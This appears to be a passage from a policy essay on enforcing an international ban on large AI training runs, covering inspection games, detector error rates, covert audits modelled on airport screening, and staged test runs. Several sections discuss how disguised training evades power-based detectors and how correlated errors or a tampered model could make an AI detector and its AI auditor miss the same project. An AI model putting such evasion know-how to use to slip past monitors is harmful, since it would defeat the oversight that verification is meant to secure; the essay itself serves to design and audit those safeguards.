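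The last row is the exception because an operator whose lawful work always triggers the detector will be inspected whether or not it violates the ban, and then faces the 30% risk. The average risk across all innocent sites is only 0.3%, which hides that about 100 operators have much less reason than the others to comply.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the theory on students in Milan. Each student could take €10 from a stranger. Those the system caught stealing kept the money but paid a €10 fine. When the system made no errors, 29% of the students stole. This rose to 81% when it let half the thieves off, and to 87% when it instead fined half the honest students. The increases were so large partly because the fine exactly cancelled the gain when there were no errors, so any error made theft profitable. The experiment supports the prediction that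 both kinds of error increase theft, but it doesn't show how much error a stronger deterrent could offset.

In a second study with 144 other students, the gap between the two kinds of error was wider, 75% against 92%. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute this to risk aversion, since losing €10 hurts an honest student with €10 more than it hurts a thief with €20. When they changed the starting sums to equalise this effect, wrongful fines no longer did more damage than wrongful acquittals. A small computing firm may likewise respond to *q*₀ more strongly than the formula implies if a mistaken halt could bankrupt it.

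The formula also covers only one of two kinds of mistake, as Lando (2004) argues in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* If a camera misreads a car's speed, a careful driver may have to pay a speeding fine, which makes careful driving less worthwhile. If it misreads a number plate, a driver may have to pay someone else's fine. He faces that risk whether or not he speeds, so it doesn't change his incentive to drive carefully.

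Most of a detector's false alarms misjudge what a site is doing. A different error would occur if a forbidden model appeared online and investigators blamed the wrong laboratory. This might weaken deterrence, because the investigation would stop and the real developer would escape. Lando considers this effect small for ordinary crime. Even if wrongful convictions equalled a tenth of all offences, and avoiding each one gave a 30% chance of convicting the real offender, avoiding them all would raise an offender's chance of conviction by only about three percentage points. This small average effect is less reassuring when the developer who escapes is running the one project that matters.

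### Lawful operators who hold back or leave

An innocent operator who fears punishment can also go out of business or move away. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activities.

How strongly error rates change behaviour depends on the penalty. A site with 10,000 H100s would have about $300 million worth of chips and earn about $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. If the penalty were confiscation of the chips, a wrongful-punishment rate of 0.02% a year would cost an innocent owner an average of about $60,000 a year. At an innocent site that resembles a prohibited one, where the rate is 30%, the expected loss would be about $90 million a year, which few businesses could survive. If the penalty were a five-day halt, the same site would lose an average of about $720,000 a year, or 0.4% of its income.

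An authority might try to make up for an inaccurate test with harsher penalties. With *q*₁ at 90% and *q*₀ at 30%, it would have to raise the penalty from 100 to 150 to again deter violations that gain the operator up to 90. This would also raise an innocent operator's expected loss from 30 to 45.

Other operators will stay but take extra care. Lando explains that a driver who fears an inaccurate camera can slow down, so errors may produce too much compliance instead of too little. A developer allowed to use 10^22 FLOP without permission might stop at half that amount, and a company running bulk inference might schedule it irregularly to avoid a steady rhythm. Some of this caution would help the authority by making lawful and forbidden work easier to tell apart. But caution only makes sense if the operator can influence the reading. A company whose alarms come from its chips' power controllers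 can't prevent them by training smaller models.

Compensation addresses both problems. Fon and Schäfer (2007), in *State Liability for Wrongful Conviction*, argue that compensating wrongly convicted people deters some others from committing crimes. In the formula, compensation reduces the innocent operator's loss, so if *q*₀ is 30%, full compensation raises the largest deterred gain from 60 to 90, and half compensation raises it to 75. However, the authority must recognise its mistakes before it can pay for them, and Fon and Schäfer warn that liability may distort judges' decisions.

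### A game between an authority and an operator

So far *q*₁ has been fixed, but an authority also adjusts its inspections to what it expects operators to do. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s, at first for arms control. The table below shows a simple version with invented values. An inspection costs 1, always reveals a violation in time to stop it, and never leads to a false accusation. A missed violation counts as a loss of 100 for the authority.

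| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority inspects** | Authority −1, operator 0 | Authority −1, operator −90 |
| **Authority does not inspect** | Authority 0, operator 0 | Authority −100, operator +10 |

No fixed pair of choices by the authority and the operator is stable. If the authority always inspected, the operator would comply, and the authority would then save money by not inspecting. If it never inspected, the operator would break the rules, and inspections would become worthwhile. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to change its behaviour.

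1. The authority is indifferent when the cost of inspecting equals the expected cost of not inspecting. If *v* is the probability of a violation, that means 1 = 100*v*, so *v* is 1%.
2. The operator is indifferent when the expected gain from violating equals the expected penalty. If *i* is the probability of an inspection, that means 10 × (1 − *i*) = 90*i*, so *i* is 10%.

The violation rate therefore depends on the authority's losses, and the inspection rate depends on the operator's. The 1% violation rate is the same as the action threshold for an inspection given earlier. If the authority considered a miss 2,000 times as bad as an inspection, the equilibrium violation rate would be 0.05%, which is the base rate in the running example.

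In 1989 the political scientist George Tsebelis concluded from games like this one that raising the penalty does not reduce violations in equilibrium. If the penalty rises from 90 to 190, the equilibrium inspection rate falls to 5% and the violation rate stays at 1%. Operators may violate less at first, but the authority then finds fewer violations and inspects less, until violating is as attractive as before. Halving the cost of inspections, however, would halve the violation rate.

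Tsebelis's result depends on the authority deciding each time whether an inspection is worth its cost, and on enough operators being willing to violate if nobody was looking. If only 5 of 10,000 ever would, random inspections at these costs would not be worthwhile, and the authority would need a detector or a tip to know where to look.

### Announcing the policy in advance

An authority can escape this equilibrium by choosing its inspection rate first and sticking to it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, pointed out that an inspector can openly announce how often inspections will take place, but an operator who has promised to comply can't openly threaten to break the promise. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call this kind of commitment by the inspector "inspector leadership".

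In the example, an announced rate of 11% is enough to make compliance the better choice, because a violator would expect to gain 10 × 89% = 8.9 and lose 90 × 11% = 9.9. The table compares the results for 10,000 sites.

| Policy | Inspections | Violators | Missed violators | Total cost to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, penalty 90 | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 10,000 |
| No commitment, penalty 190 | 500 | 100 | 95 | 10,000 |
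| Announced rate of 11%, penalty 90 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Announced rate of 6%, penalty 190 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

One hundred extra inspections eliminate all the violations. Larger penalties also become useful again, because they reduce the number of inspections the authority has to promise. They may also determine whether deterrence works at all. An authority that could inspect only 7% of sites would deter violations with a penalty of 190 but not with one of 90.

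The promised inspection rate is hard to maintain, because after several years without a violation a finance ministry will ask why the authority still carries out 1,100 inspections a year. Governments could make any cut visible by writing the rate into the treaty, funding it several years ahead and choosing the sites by public lottery. The authority should publish the rate but keep the selected sites secret until the inspectors set out.

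The draft treaty's limit of twenty challenge inspections per country makes random visits too rare to be a useful deterrent. Forty visits to 10,000 sites is a rate of 0.4%, which would deter an operator only if the penalty were about 250 times the gain. Sending inspectors to the sites where a detector gives the strongest alarms could raise a violator's chance of a visit to 57%, as calculated earlier, and the chance of a confirmed finding to about 51%. A penalty slightly smaller than the gain would then be enough to deter violations.

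Once a policy deters violations, making it more sensitive may not be worth the extra false alarms. With the four scores in the earlier table, and allowing for violations that inspectors miss, the probability of punishment is 36% if inspectors visit only sites with a very high score and 85.5% if they visit the top two groups. If no operator would gain more than 30 from a violation and the penalty is 100, both policies deter everyone, but the first sends inspectors to about 10 innocent sites a year and the second to about 100. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) observes that avoiding false alarms is in both sides' interest. Operators who intend to comply therefore have a reason to help the authority calibrate its detector.

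A government that expected superintelligence to put it beyond the reach of any penalty might value success at 1,000 instead of 10. With a penalty of 90, the authority would then need at least a 92% chance of stopping the project in time to deter it. The running example's 85.5% would fall short even if every finding came before the deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls this deadline the critical time, the longest inspectors can take to detect illegal activity and still meet the agreement's objectives.

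### What success does to the alarms

When a detector deters violations, a larger share of its alarms are false. If the number of violators falls from five to one, precision drops to 0.9% for a first alarm and 30% for a confirmed one, as calculated earlier. If no violators remain, the detector still raises about 100 alarms a year, all of them false. An official who judged the detector by its precision would therefore mistake successful deterrence for a failure of the detector.

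When only one violator is left, a first alarm no longer justifies an inspection by itself, so an authority that considered each case separately would stop inspecting. Operators would notice, as in Tsebelis's game, and some might start violating again. The authority should therefore count the violations that inspections prevent as part of their value, and keep inspecting at the announced rate in quiet years. Because inspections are cheap, this reasoning supports inspecting operators who are probably innocent, but not punishing them.

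The violators who remain will also be harder to detect than average. Suppose 25 operators would each gain 60 from a violation, and every true alarm leads to a penalty of 100. Twenty of them cannot disguise their work, so the detector would catch 95% of them. The other five can use a disguise that lowers detection to 43%, the worst result in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. The first twenty comply because their expected penalty of 95 exceeds the gain, while the other five go ahead because theirs is only 43.

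The authority has prevented 80% of the violations, leaving five violators a year, as in the running example, but its sensitivity to them is 43% instead of 95%. It catches about two a year, and its precision is 2.1%. If it still assumed 95% sensitivity, it would infer from those two cases that there were only about two violators. These figures would omit operators with access to a secret site, the weakest route in the earlier example.

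Better detection can also lead those hiding a project to speed it up. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe three strategies for a state that wants nuclear weapons. It can hedge by building up its abilities within a lawful civilian programme, hide by developing weapons in secret, or sprint by racing openly for a bomb before anyone can stop it. They argue that a sudden leap in detection might force a hiding state to pause, dismantle its programme or sprint. Such leaps may be common, because in their account governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis, while the technology that helps proliferators advances steadily.

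A policy of announcing everything in advance gives secret AI projects time to act before a new detector starts. A project with a month's notice could use the month to run its chips at full capacity. One remedy is to offer a lower penalty to violators who report themselves before the detector starts. A violator with a 43% chance of a penalty of 100 should prefer a certain penalty of 40. The offer slightly weakens deterrence, since future violators may expect a similar offer.

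Penalties should also rise with the size of the violation, so that someone who has already broken a rule still has a reason not to do something worse. Polinsky and Shavell call this effect marginal deterrence. If a laboratory already faced the maximum penalty for going slightly over the limit, it would have no such reason to avoid a larger violation.

### When one government answers for thousands of sites

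A rate of wrongful findings that is negligible for an operator may be serious for a government. If a country has 5,000 innocent sites and inspectors wrongly confirm violations at 0.02% of them each year, its government can expect an average of one wrongful finding a year. The chance of at least one in any given year is about 63%.

False findings weaken deterrence most if any confirmed violation triggers the same sanctions against the whole country. A government that ran one secret project at a monitored site would have about a 95% chance of sanctions in a given year, and one that complied would still have a 63% chance. The difference is only 32 percentage points, compared with 85.5 if there were no false findings, so false findings remove almost two thirds of the deterrent. If each finding carried its own penalty, the government would face the same wrongful penalties whether or not it cheated,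 and cheating would still add an 85.5% chance of a further penalty. Sanctions should therefore apply to individual findings, in proportion to what inspectors found.

A government might also leave the agreement because it decided that staying was no longer worth the accusations. A leader who remembers the invasion of Iraq may see little to gain from complying or from admitting inspectors. One departure could lead to others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that states may be unwilling to restrain themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same.

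Some governments would stay in the agreement but turn inspectors away. The same paper notes that an authority could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat it as a procedural offence. The procedural approach is safer where false alarms are common, because innocent governments will then refuse too, which makes a refusal weaker evidence of guilt.

The paper also suggests requiring several parties to approve enforcement. If a review panel rejected 90% of the wrongful findings and 10% of the correct ones, the innocent country's annual risk of sanctions would fall from 63% to about 10%. Even if every finding carried the same sanctions, cheating would then raise the risk by about 70 percentage points instead of 32. If the panel's members protected their allies and blocked half of the correct findings, the increase would be about 39 points, still better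 than with no panel.

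## Auditing the error rates

Governments that accept some risk of wrongful findings will want proof that the risk is as small as the authority promised. The authority therefore has to measure the detector's errors after deploying it, and keep measuring them as chips, software and violators' methods change.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a detector has examined *n* innocent cases without a false alarm. Its false-positive rate *f* may still be above zero, because a detector with that rate has a chance of (1 − *f*)^*n* of getting through *n* cases without an error. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately

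*f* = 3 ÷ *n*

The same reasoning applies to sensitivity. A detector that catches 95% of violations has just under a 5% chance (0.95^59) of catching 59 in a row. If a detector catches all 59 of 59 staged violations, the authority can claim with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%. If the detector misses one, the authority needs 93 tests in total to make the same claim.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | With one error |
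|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false positives per site-year | 300 innocent site-years | 470 |
| At most 1 in 19,000 per site-year | 57,000 innocent site-years | 90,000 |
| At least 90% sensitivity | 29 violations | 46 |
| At least 95% sensitivity | 59 violations | 93 |
| At least 99% sensitivity | 299 violations | 473 |

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 19,000 innocent site-years would give the running example a precision of 90%. A test of 57,000 innocent site-years, which a detector passes only if it raises no false alarms, would take nearly six years of monitoring all 10,000 sites. A detector that only just met the standard would average three false alarms in that time and have a 5% chance of passing. Even a detector ten times better would fail about a quarter of the time. An authority should therefore aim for a detector much better than the standard it has to prove, or plan for a larger test.

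The authority can't establish the detector's sensitivity from real violations. If five occurred in a year and the detector caught them all, the authority could claim with 95% confidence only that sensitivity was at least 55%. To claim at least 95%, it would need 59 violations, all detected, which would take about twelve years at that rate. It would also have to know about every violation in that period, including any the detector had missed.

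The arithmetic also assumes independent cases. Six years of records from a site whose workload never changes provide little more evidence than one year. In their simulated test of a day's monitoring, Kimpson and colleagues treated each day as one case because its 288 five-minute windows shared the same background work. They recorded 3 false alarms in 2,000 innocent days, or 1.5 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 4.4. That is consistent with their design limit of 1 per 1,000, but also with a rate four times as high. For 10,000 sites and a test that restarts every day, the upper end of the interval would mean 44 false alarms a day, compared with 10 at the design limit.

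### What the case files leave out

An authority's own case files cannot replace staged tests as a measure of sensitivity, because inspectors visit only sites that have raised an alarm. In the running example, a year's files would show about 105 alarms, each followed by an inspection, and four confirmed violators. All four raised an alarm, so the apparent sensitivity is 100%. It would be 100% for any detector that found at least one violator, however many it missed. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

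The problem gets worse if engineers use the files to retrain the detector. The confirmed cases are violations it already detects. If the engineers label every unflagged site as innocent, they also train it to treat any disguise it missed as a sign of innocence.

False alarms are easier to count because inspectors visit every site that raises one. A count of 100 in a year would put the false-positive rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%. But inspectors also make mistakes, and each lookalike they wrongly confirm as a violator raises the detector's apparent precision. If they wrongly confirmed 30% of lookalikes, they would record about 34 violators among 105 alarms, an apparent precision of 33%, when the true figure was 4.5%.

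### Looking where there was no alarm

The most direct remedy is to inspect a random sample of the unflagged sites, of which the running example has about 9,895. If inspectors visited 100 and found no violations, the authority could conclude only that fewer than 3% were violators, so there could still be nearly 300. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five hidden violators, it would need to visit about 4,460 sites, according to the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use. Random visits can expose a detector that fails on a large scale, but they can't confirm a low miss rate when violations are rare.

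Audit visits also produce wrongful findings. If inspectors wrongly confirm violations at 2% of innocent sites, 4,460 visits would yield about 89 false findings and at most five true ones. Findings from audit visits therefore need a higher standard of proof than findings from visits prompted by an alarm. For example, another team could be required to confirm them using different evidence.

Inspectors will find more of the missed violators per visit if they concentrate on sites that came close to raising an alarm. In the earlier table of four detector scores, about 900 sites have a moderate score, and they include four fifths of the violators that the detector misses. A visit to one of them is about nine times as likely to find a violator as a visit to an unflagged site chosen at random. That advantage disappears if well-disguised violators get low scores, so some visits should still go to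 unflagged sites chosen at random.

The authority can also estimate misses by comparing what independent channels find. Suppose the detector leads to four violators and a whistleblower programme to three, and two of them are on both lists. The programme found two of the detector's four, so it seems to find about half of all violators. If its three are half, there are six in all:

4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6

Together, the two lists contain five different violators, so the estimate is that one escaped both. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Unlike random inspection, the method can also provide some information about sites missing from the authority's list, provided both channels could have found them.

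With such small numbers, one case changes the estimate substantially. If only one violator were on both lists, the estimate would be twelve in all, with six missed. If three were on both, it would be four in all, with none missed. The estimate also goes wrong if the channels are not independent. If there were four more violators whom neither channel could detect, the lists would be the same, so the authority would still estimate six when there were ten. Channels that search different places rarely find the same violator, which makes the estimate of the number missed too large. Passing tips between channels increases the overlap and makes that estimate too small, so each channel should submit its list under seal before seeing the other's.

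Checking against a second list can reveal misses even without an estimate of how many there are. *TSA* (Roth, 2015), testimony to Congress by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, describes an audit that compared more than 900,000 airport workers with a counterterrorism centre's records. The audit found 73 people with terrorism-related codes who held valid passes to secure areas. The usual vetting had missed them, and officials said the rules prevented their agency from receiving all the codes.

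### Covert tests at American airports

In a seeded test, an auditor stages a violation or an innocent case without telling the people who operate the detector. Because the auditor knows the right answer in advance, the auditor can see when the detector misses a violation. Airport security is a well-documented precedent. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at about 440 American airports, and undercover testers regularly try to carry mock weapons through its checkpoints.

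In 2015 the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) tested a partly automated system for screening airport passengers. The tests covered body scanners, the software that marks suspicious areas on an outline of the passenger, and the screeners who respond, according to *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS OIG, 2015). The results are secret, but officials briefed on them told ABC News that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). If that is right, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 1% to 12%. Seventy tests were enough to show that this system performed badly, though they would barely be enough to show that a good detector was good.

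In one test, an undercover agent set off a metal detector, but the screener who then searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back. A test of the machine alone would have counted this as a success. An auditor of an AI ban should likewise follow a staged violation through the analysts' review and the inspection, and record where detection failed.

A former head of the TSA had objected that the testers in earlier tests were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. The objection is reasonable where experts do the testing and most real attackers are amateurs. It applies poorly to the 2015 tests, whose auditors, according to Roth, had no special knowledge or training and got consistent results at eight airports of different sizes. It would also be weak for an AI ban, because the violator might be a government with its own experts.

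Two years later, a source told ABC News that a failure rate of 80% in new tests was "in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). Nobody outside the government can tell whether this apparent improvement was real without knowing how many tests there were and how difficult they were.

The result of a covert test also depends on who runs it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, compared tests by airports' own staff with tests of the same scenarios by headquarters staff. In three successive half-years, checkpoint screeners did better on the local tests, by a wider margin than the TSA's quality standard allowed. GAO's observers found some likely reasons. At one airport, the local test coordinator was standing at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a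 test because officials used the same bag every time.

GAO had already reported in 2016 that the TSA's own tests probably overstated performance, after an independent contractor got worse results. Zenko adds in *How Not to Red Team* that the contractor got these results at forty airports, and that local managers had struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. In 2019 the TSA was still sending the locally produced detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of its performance.

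A separate TSA office used better methods. It told an airport's security director about a test only moments before it began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after one round because word of the test would spread. It chose airports at random, decided in advance which results to exclude, and reported detection rates with confidence intervals within the government. An auditor of computing sites could copy these methods.

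The auditor would also have to choose scenarios that match the threat. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 possible attacks through its faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but GAO found that only one of the 30 scenarios that airports tested the following year used such a lane. An auditor who staged runs only at sites declared for inference would similarly learn little about how often violations are missed at sites with permission to train.

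### Staging a prohibited run

A staged run has to look like a banned one to the detector without producing a dangerous model. If the detector is supposed to raise an alarm within a day, the test can end after a day, even if the run is still below the 10^24 FLOP limit. In that time, a cluster of 1,000 H100s will have performed about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, each test costs $48,000, and 59 tests cost about $2.8 million. The auditor can train the model on scrambled text, so that it learns nothing useful, and delete its parameters afterwards.

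Under the 2025 draft treaty, a run of that size needs advance approval, which the analysts would see when they checked the records. The treaty would therefore have to let a small office approve tests confidentially. Before each test, that office should give every government that might detect the run a dated, encrypted description of it. Otherwise a government caught training in secret could claim that it had been conducting a test. Someone who can stop the authority's response must also know about the test, so that the response ends before anyone orders a halt or accuses a government.

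*AI Integrity* (2026) gives similar advice for exercises in which government teams would attack AI companies' systems. It recommends using isolated clusters and copies of training systems, since an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. It concedes that such exercises are less realistic and may not be realistic enough. A permanent cluster for testing a detector would soon be as recognisable as the TSA's bag. The auditor could instead rent chips at ordinary commercial sites, using a different site for each test.

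Staged runs can differ from real ones in less obvious ways. The energy a chip uses depends partly on the numbers it multiplies, so training on scrambled text may draw different power from training on real text. The auditor should first compare the power draw of the two in small, permitted runs. A staged run also lacks the history of a real project, which has to buy chips and recruit staff who may talk. The test therefore measures how well the authority detects the run itself, but gives little evidence of how well it would detect a project through customs records or whistleblowers.

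The largest difference between staged and real violations is that auditors can only stage disguises they have thought of. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built caught every disguise in its training data, but when they added a new group of disguises in their third round of tests, it caught only 48% to 57% of those runs. An auditor who reused old disguises would report a sensitivity of 100%, while a new disguise might escape half the time. A separate team that has not seen the detector's training data should therefore invent some new disguises for every audit. The auditor should also report results for each type of disguise, because a good average can hide a disguise that nearly always works. This requires many more tests. For 20 types, showing 95% sensitivity to each would take 1,180 runs without a miss, while ten runs of each type without a miss would support a claim of only 74%.

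Frequent testing also changes the mix of alarms that analysts see. If the auditor stages 59 violations a year in the running example, the detector will raise about 56 alarms for staged runs, five for real violators and 100 for innocent sites. Real or staged violations will then account for 38% of alarms, compared with 4.5% without the tests. This may keep analysts alert, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But twelve of every thirteen true alarms will be tests, and analysts may start to treat a real violation as another test. They should therefore handle every alarm as real until the test office intervenes. The authority must also exclude staged cases from the precision it publishes.

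### An audit schedule

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Continuously | The software logs every score, including those too low for an alarm, with its version number and alarm threshold. Reviewers log their decisions and reasons. |
| Monthly | The auditor stages five violations and five lawful jobs that resemble training, at sites drawn by lot. |
| Quarterly | The auditor examines the causes of false alarms and failed tests, the outcomes of appeals, and a random sample of findings that nobody appealed. |
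| Yearly | Inspectors visit some unflagged sites, the auditor compares the lists from independent channels, and the authority publishes its error rates with intervals. |
| Before any major change | Engineers rerun old readings through the new software, and the auditor stages fresh runs. |

The causes of errors matter as much as their number. In 2008 GAO urged the TSA to record why screeners failed covert tests. Erbacher makes the same argument about false alarms in computer security, where he says researchers usually report the number without comment. He cites a survey of large companies in which 37% of security executives received more than 10,000 alerts a month. Of those alerts, 52% were false and 64% repeated others. If an authority logged repeated alerts as separate cases, one misunderstood cooling system could dominate its error statistics.

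A separate body with its own budget should hold the test cases, not the engineers who build the detector or the officials who use it. It should retire each case once the engineers have used it to diagnose a failure, because they will build the next version of the software with knowledge of that case. It also needs access to the authority's records without asking permission each time. Roth told Congress that letting an audited agency decide what to disclose is an inherent conflict of interest. His office had needed eighteen months to get authorisation to compare airport workers with counterterrorism records.

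Detectors need retesting when new chips appear. Rahman and Tajdari's broadly trained classifier worked well on GPU models that were not in its training data, but Nvidia made all of them, and a rival's chip might behave differently. New training methods are a greater risk to the power-meter approach, which depends on many chips pausing together. If developers adopted a method without those pauses, the detector could fail at every site at once, even if its software had not changed.

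Instruments need checking too. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 33% when the meter took one reading a second instead of two. Some simulated faults in how the power supply carried the signal roughly halved the rate. A worn or badly configured meter would make a site that is training look like one that isn't, so the auditor should stage training runs at a wide sample of sites instead of a few convenient ones. If the authority calibrates a detector on records of a facility operating without training, inspectors would have to verify that no training took place, because a detector calibrated during secret training would miss similar training later.

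Successful appeals reveal false positives that inspectors had confirmed. They are a biased sample because operators with lawyers appeal more often and, as Michigan's experience shows, many wrong findings go uncontested. The running example produces only about six confirmed findings a year, so the auditor could re-examine all of them.

The authority should decide in advance what to do when an error rate exceeds its limit. If the limit is 1% per site-year, a detector exactly at the limit would produce about 100 false alarms a year across 10,000 sites, but chance alone would push the count above 100 nearly half the time. A count above 117 would occur by chance in fewer than one year in twenty, so it is a reasonable threshold for action. Above it, the authority should suspend automatic pauses, review earlier findings that relied on the same software version, and restore the pauses only after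 a new test. If the detector misses too many violators, the authority should keep it running, add inspections, and tell governments that the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of compliance than they thought. Switching off a detector that catches half of violators would leave the authority worse off.

Each repair also needs a responsible official and a deadline. From 2015, the TSA's covert testers submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them. GAO found that by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them, and in some cases had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start the work.

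### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing the rules lets governments check that the authority treats allies and rivals alike, and deterrence works better when operators know the policy. But disclosure can help violators. When Rahman and Tajdari gave an evader access to the inner workings of the current classifier, up to 94% of the disguised training escaped detection until they retrained the classifier. Kimpson and colleagues warn that if an authority lists innocent signals to ignore at each facility, an operator who knows the list can imitate one.

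Both warnings concern the detector's internal details, which the public rarely needs. An authority can safely publish its action thresholds, because a violator who knows that a halt requires a 33% probability still can't tell what probability the software will assign to a particular site. The authority can also publish its limits on errors, the number of staged tests and the overall results. Publishing the alarm threshold on the detector's own scale is riskier, because it would help someone who had obtained a copy of the software. Cleared experts from each government should be able to examine both the threshold and the software. Results for individual disguises should stay secret until engineers have dealt with any weakness they reveal, since violators could choose a disguise that they knew the detector caught only 48% of the time.

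Rahman and Tajdari favour more openness. They have released their classifier and invited others to publish ways of defeating it, hoping to make it stronger. That makes sense for a research prototype, because outsiders often find flaws the designers missed and no government relies on the classifier yet. An authority could learn from the published attacks and train its own version privately, although a violator could still practise on the public one.

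Too much secrecy can prevent an agency from fixing the flaws that an audit finds. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had classified a key finding from a new covert test of airport checkpoints as top secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the inspector general issued the report, the agency that had to fix the problem had still not responded. An authority should therefore give every audit finding to at least one person who can act on it.

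The audit logs are sensitive. The article in War on the Rocks points out that even narrow compliance data could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, and that a rival could analyse stored data later with better AI. It proposes letting the inspected side verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. That conflicts with an auditor's wish to keep every reading indefinitely. A workable compromise would be to store the raw readings at the site under joint seal, delete them after a fixed period for appeals and audits, and keep only the scores and outcomes for longer.

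### When one AI system audits another

No human staff could read all those logs, so an authority will probably use AI systems to review them. The detectors discussed so far are fairly simple statistical programs, but a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, could examine operators' declarations and code. A second language model could then audit the first one's conclusions, but this is useful only if the second detects what the first missed.

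*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. Replacing both the detector and the auditor with better models could therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining errors harder for the auditor to find.

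Using an auditor model from a different developer may not help much, because models from different developers can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from three developers on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the correlation is *r*, averaging *n* equally good forecasts is as accurate as averaging *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and forecasting differs from reading logs, so the 0.77 figure is a reason for caution rather than an estimate of the correlation between auditors' errors.

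An audit could greatly understate a detector's miss rate if the AI auditor misses the same runs as the detector. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 2,000 staged runs, a miss rate of 5%, and an AI auditor reviews the records without knowing the answers. If the auditor catches 90% of prohibited runs and its errors are independent of the detector's, it would find 90 of the 100 and report a miss rate of 4.5%. If 80 of the 100 used a disguise that fooled both systems, the auditor would find only 18, or 90% of the other 20, and report 0.9%. The overlap method would also fail, because runs that both systems miss appear on neither list.

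Adding more AI auditors is only a partial remedy. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that a panel of smaller models from different families can judge better than one large model on several benchmarks, but it notes that a panel cannot by itself expose an error that all its members make. A planted fault would be worse than an accidental one. If engineers built the detector and its auditor from the same model, someone who had tampered with that model could make both ignore the same project.

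As with any second test, giving the auditor different evidence helps more than using a different brand of model. Staged runs are the best check because the test office started them itself, so it knows they were training without relying on an AI system's opinion. The office can show the same runs to both systems and count how many both miss. If the detector misses 5% and the auditor 10%, both should miss about one of 200 staged runs if their errors are independent, and about ten if the auditor misses everything the detector does.
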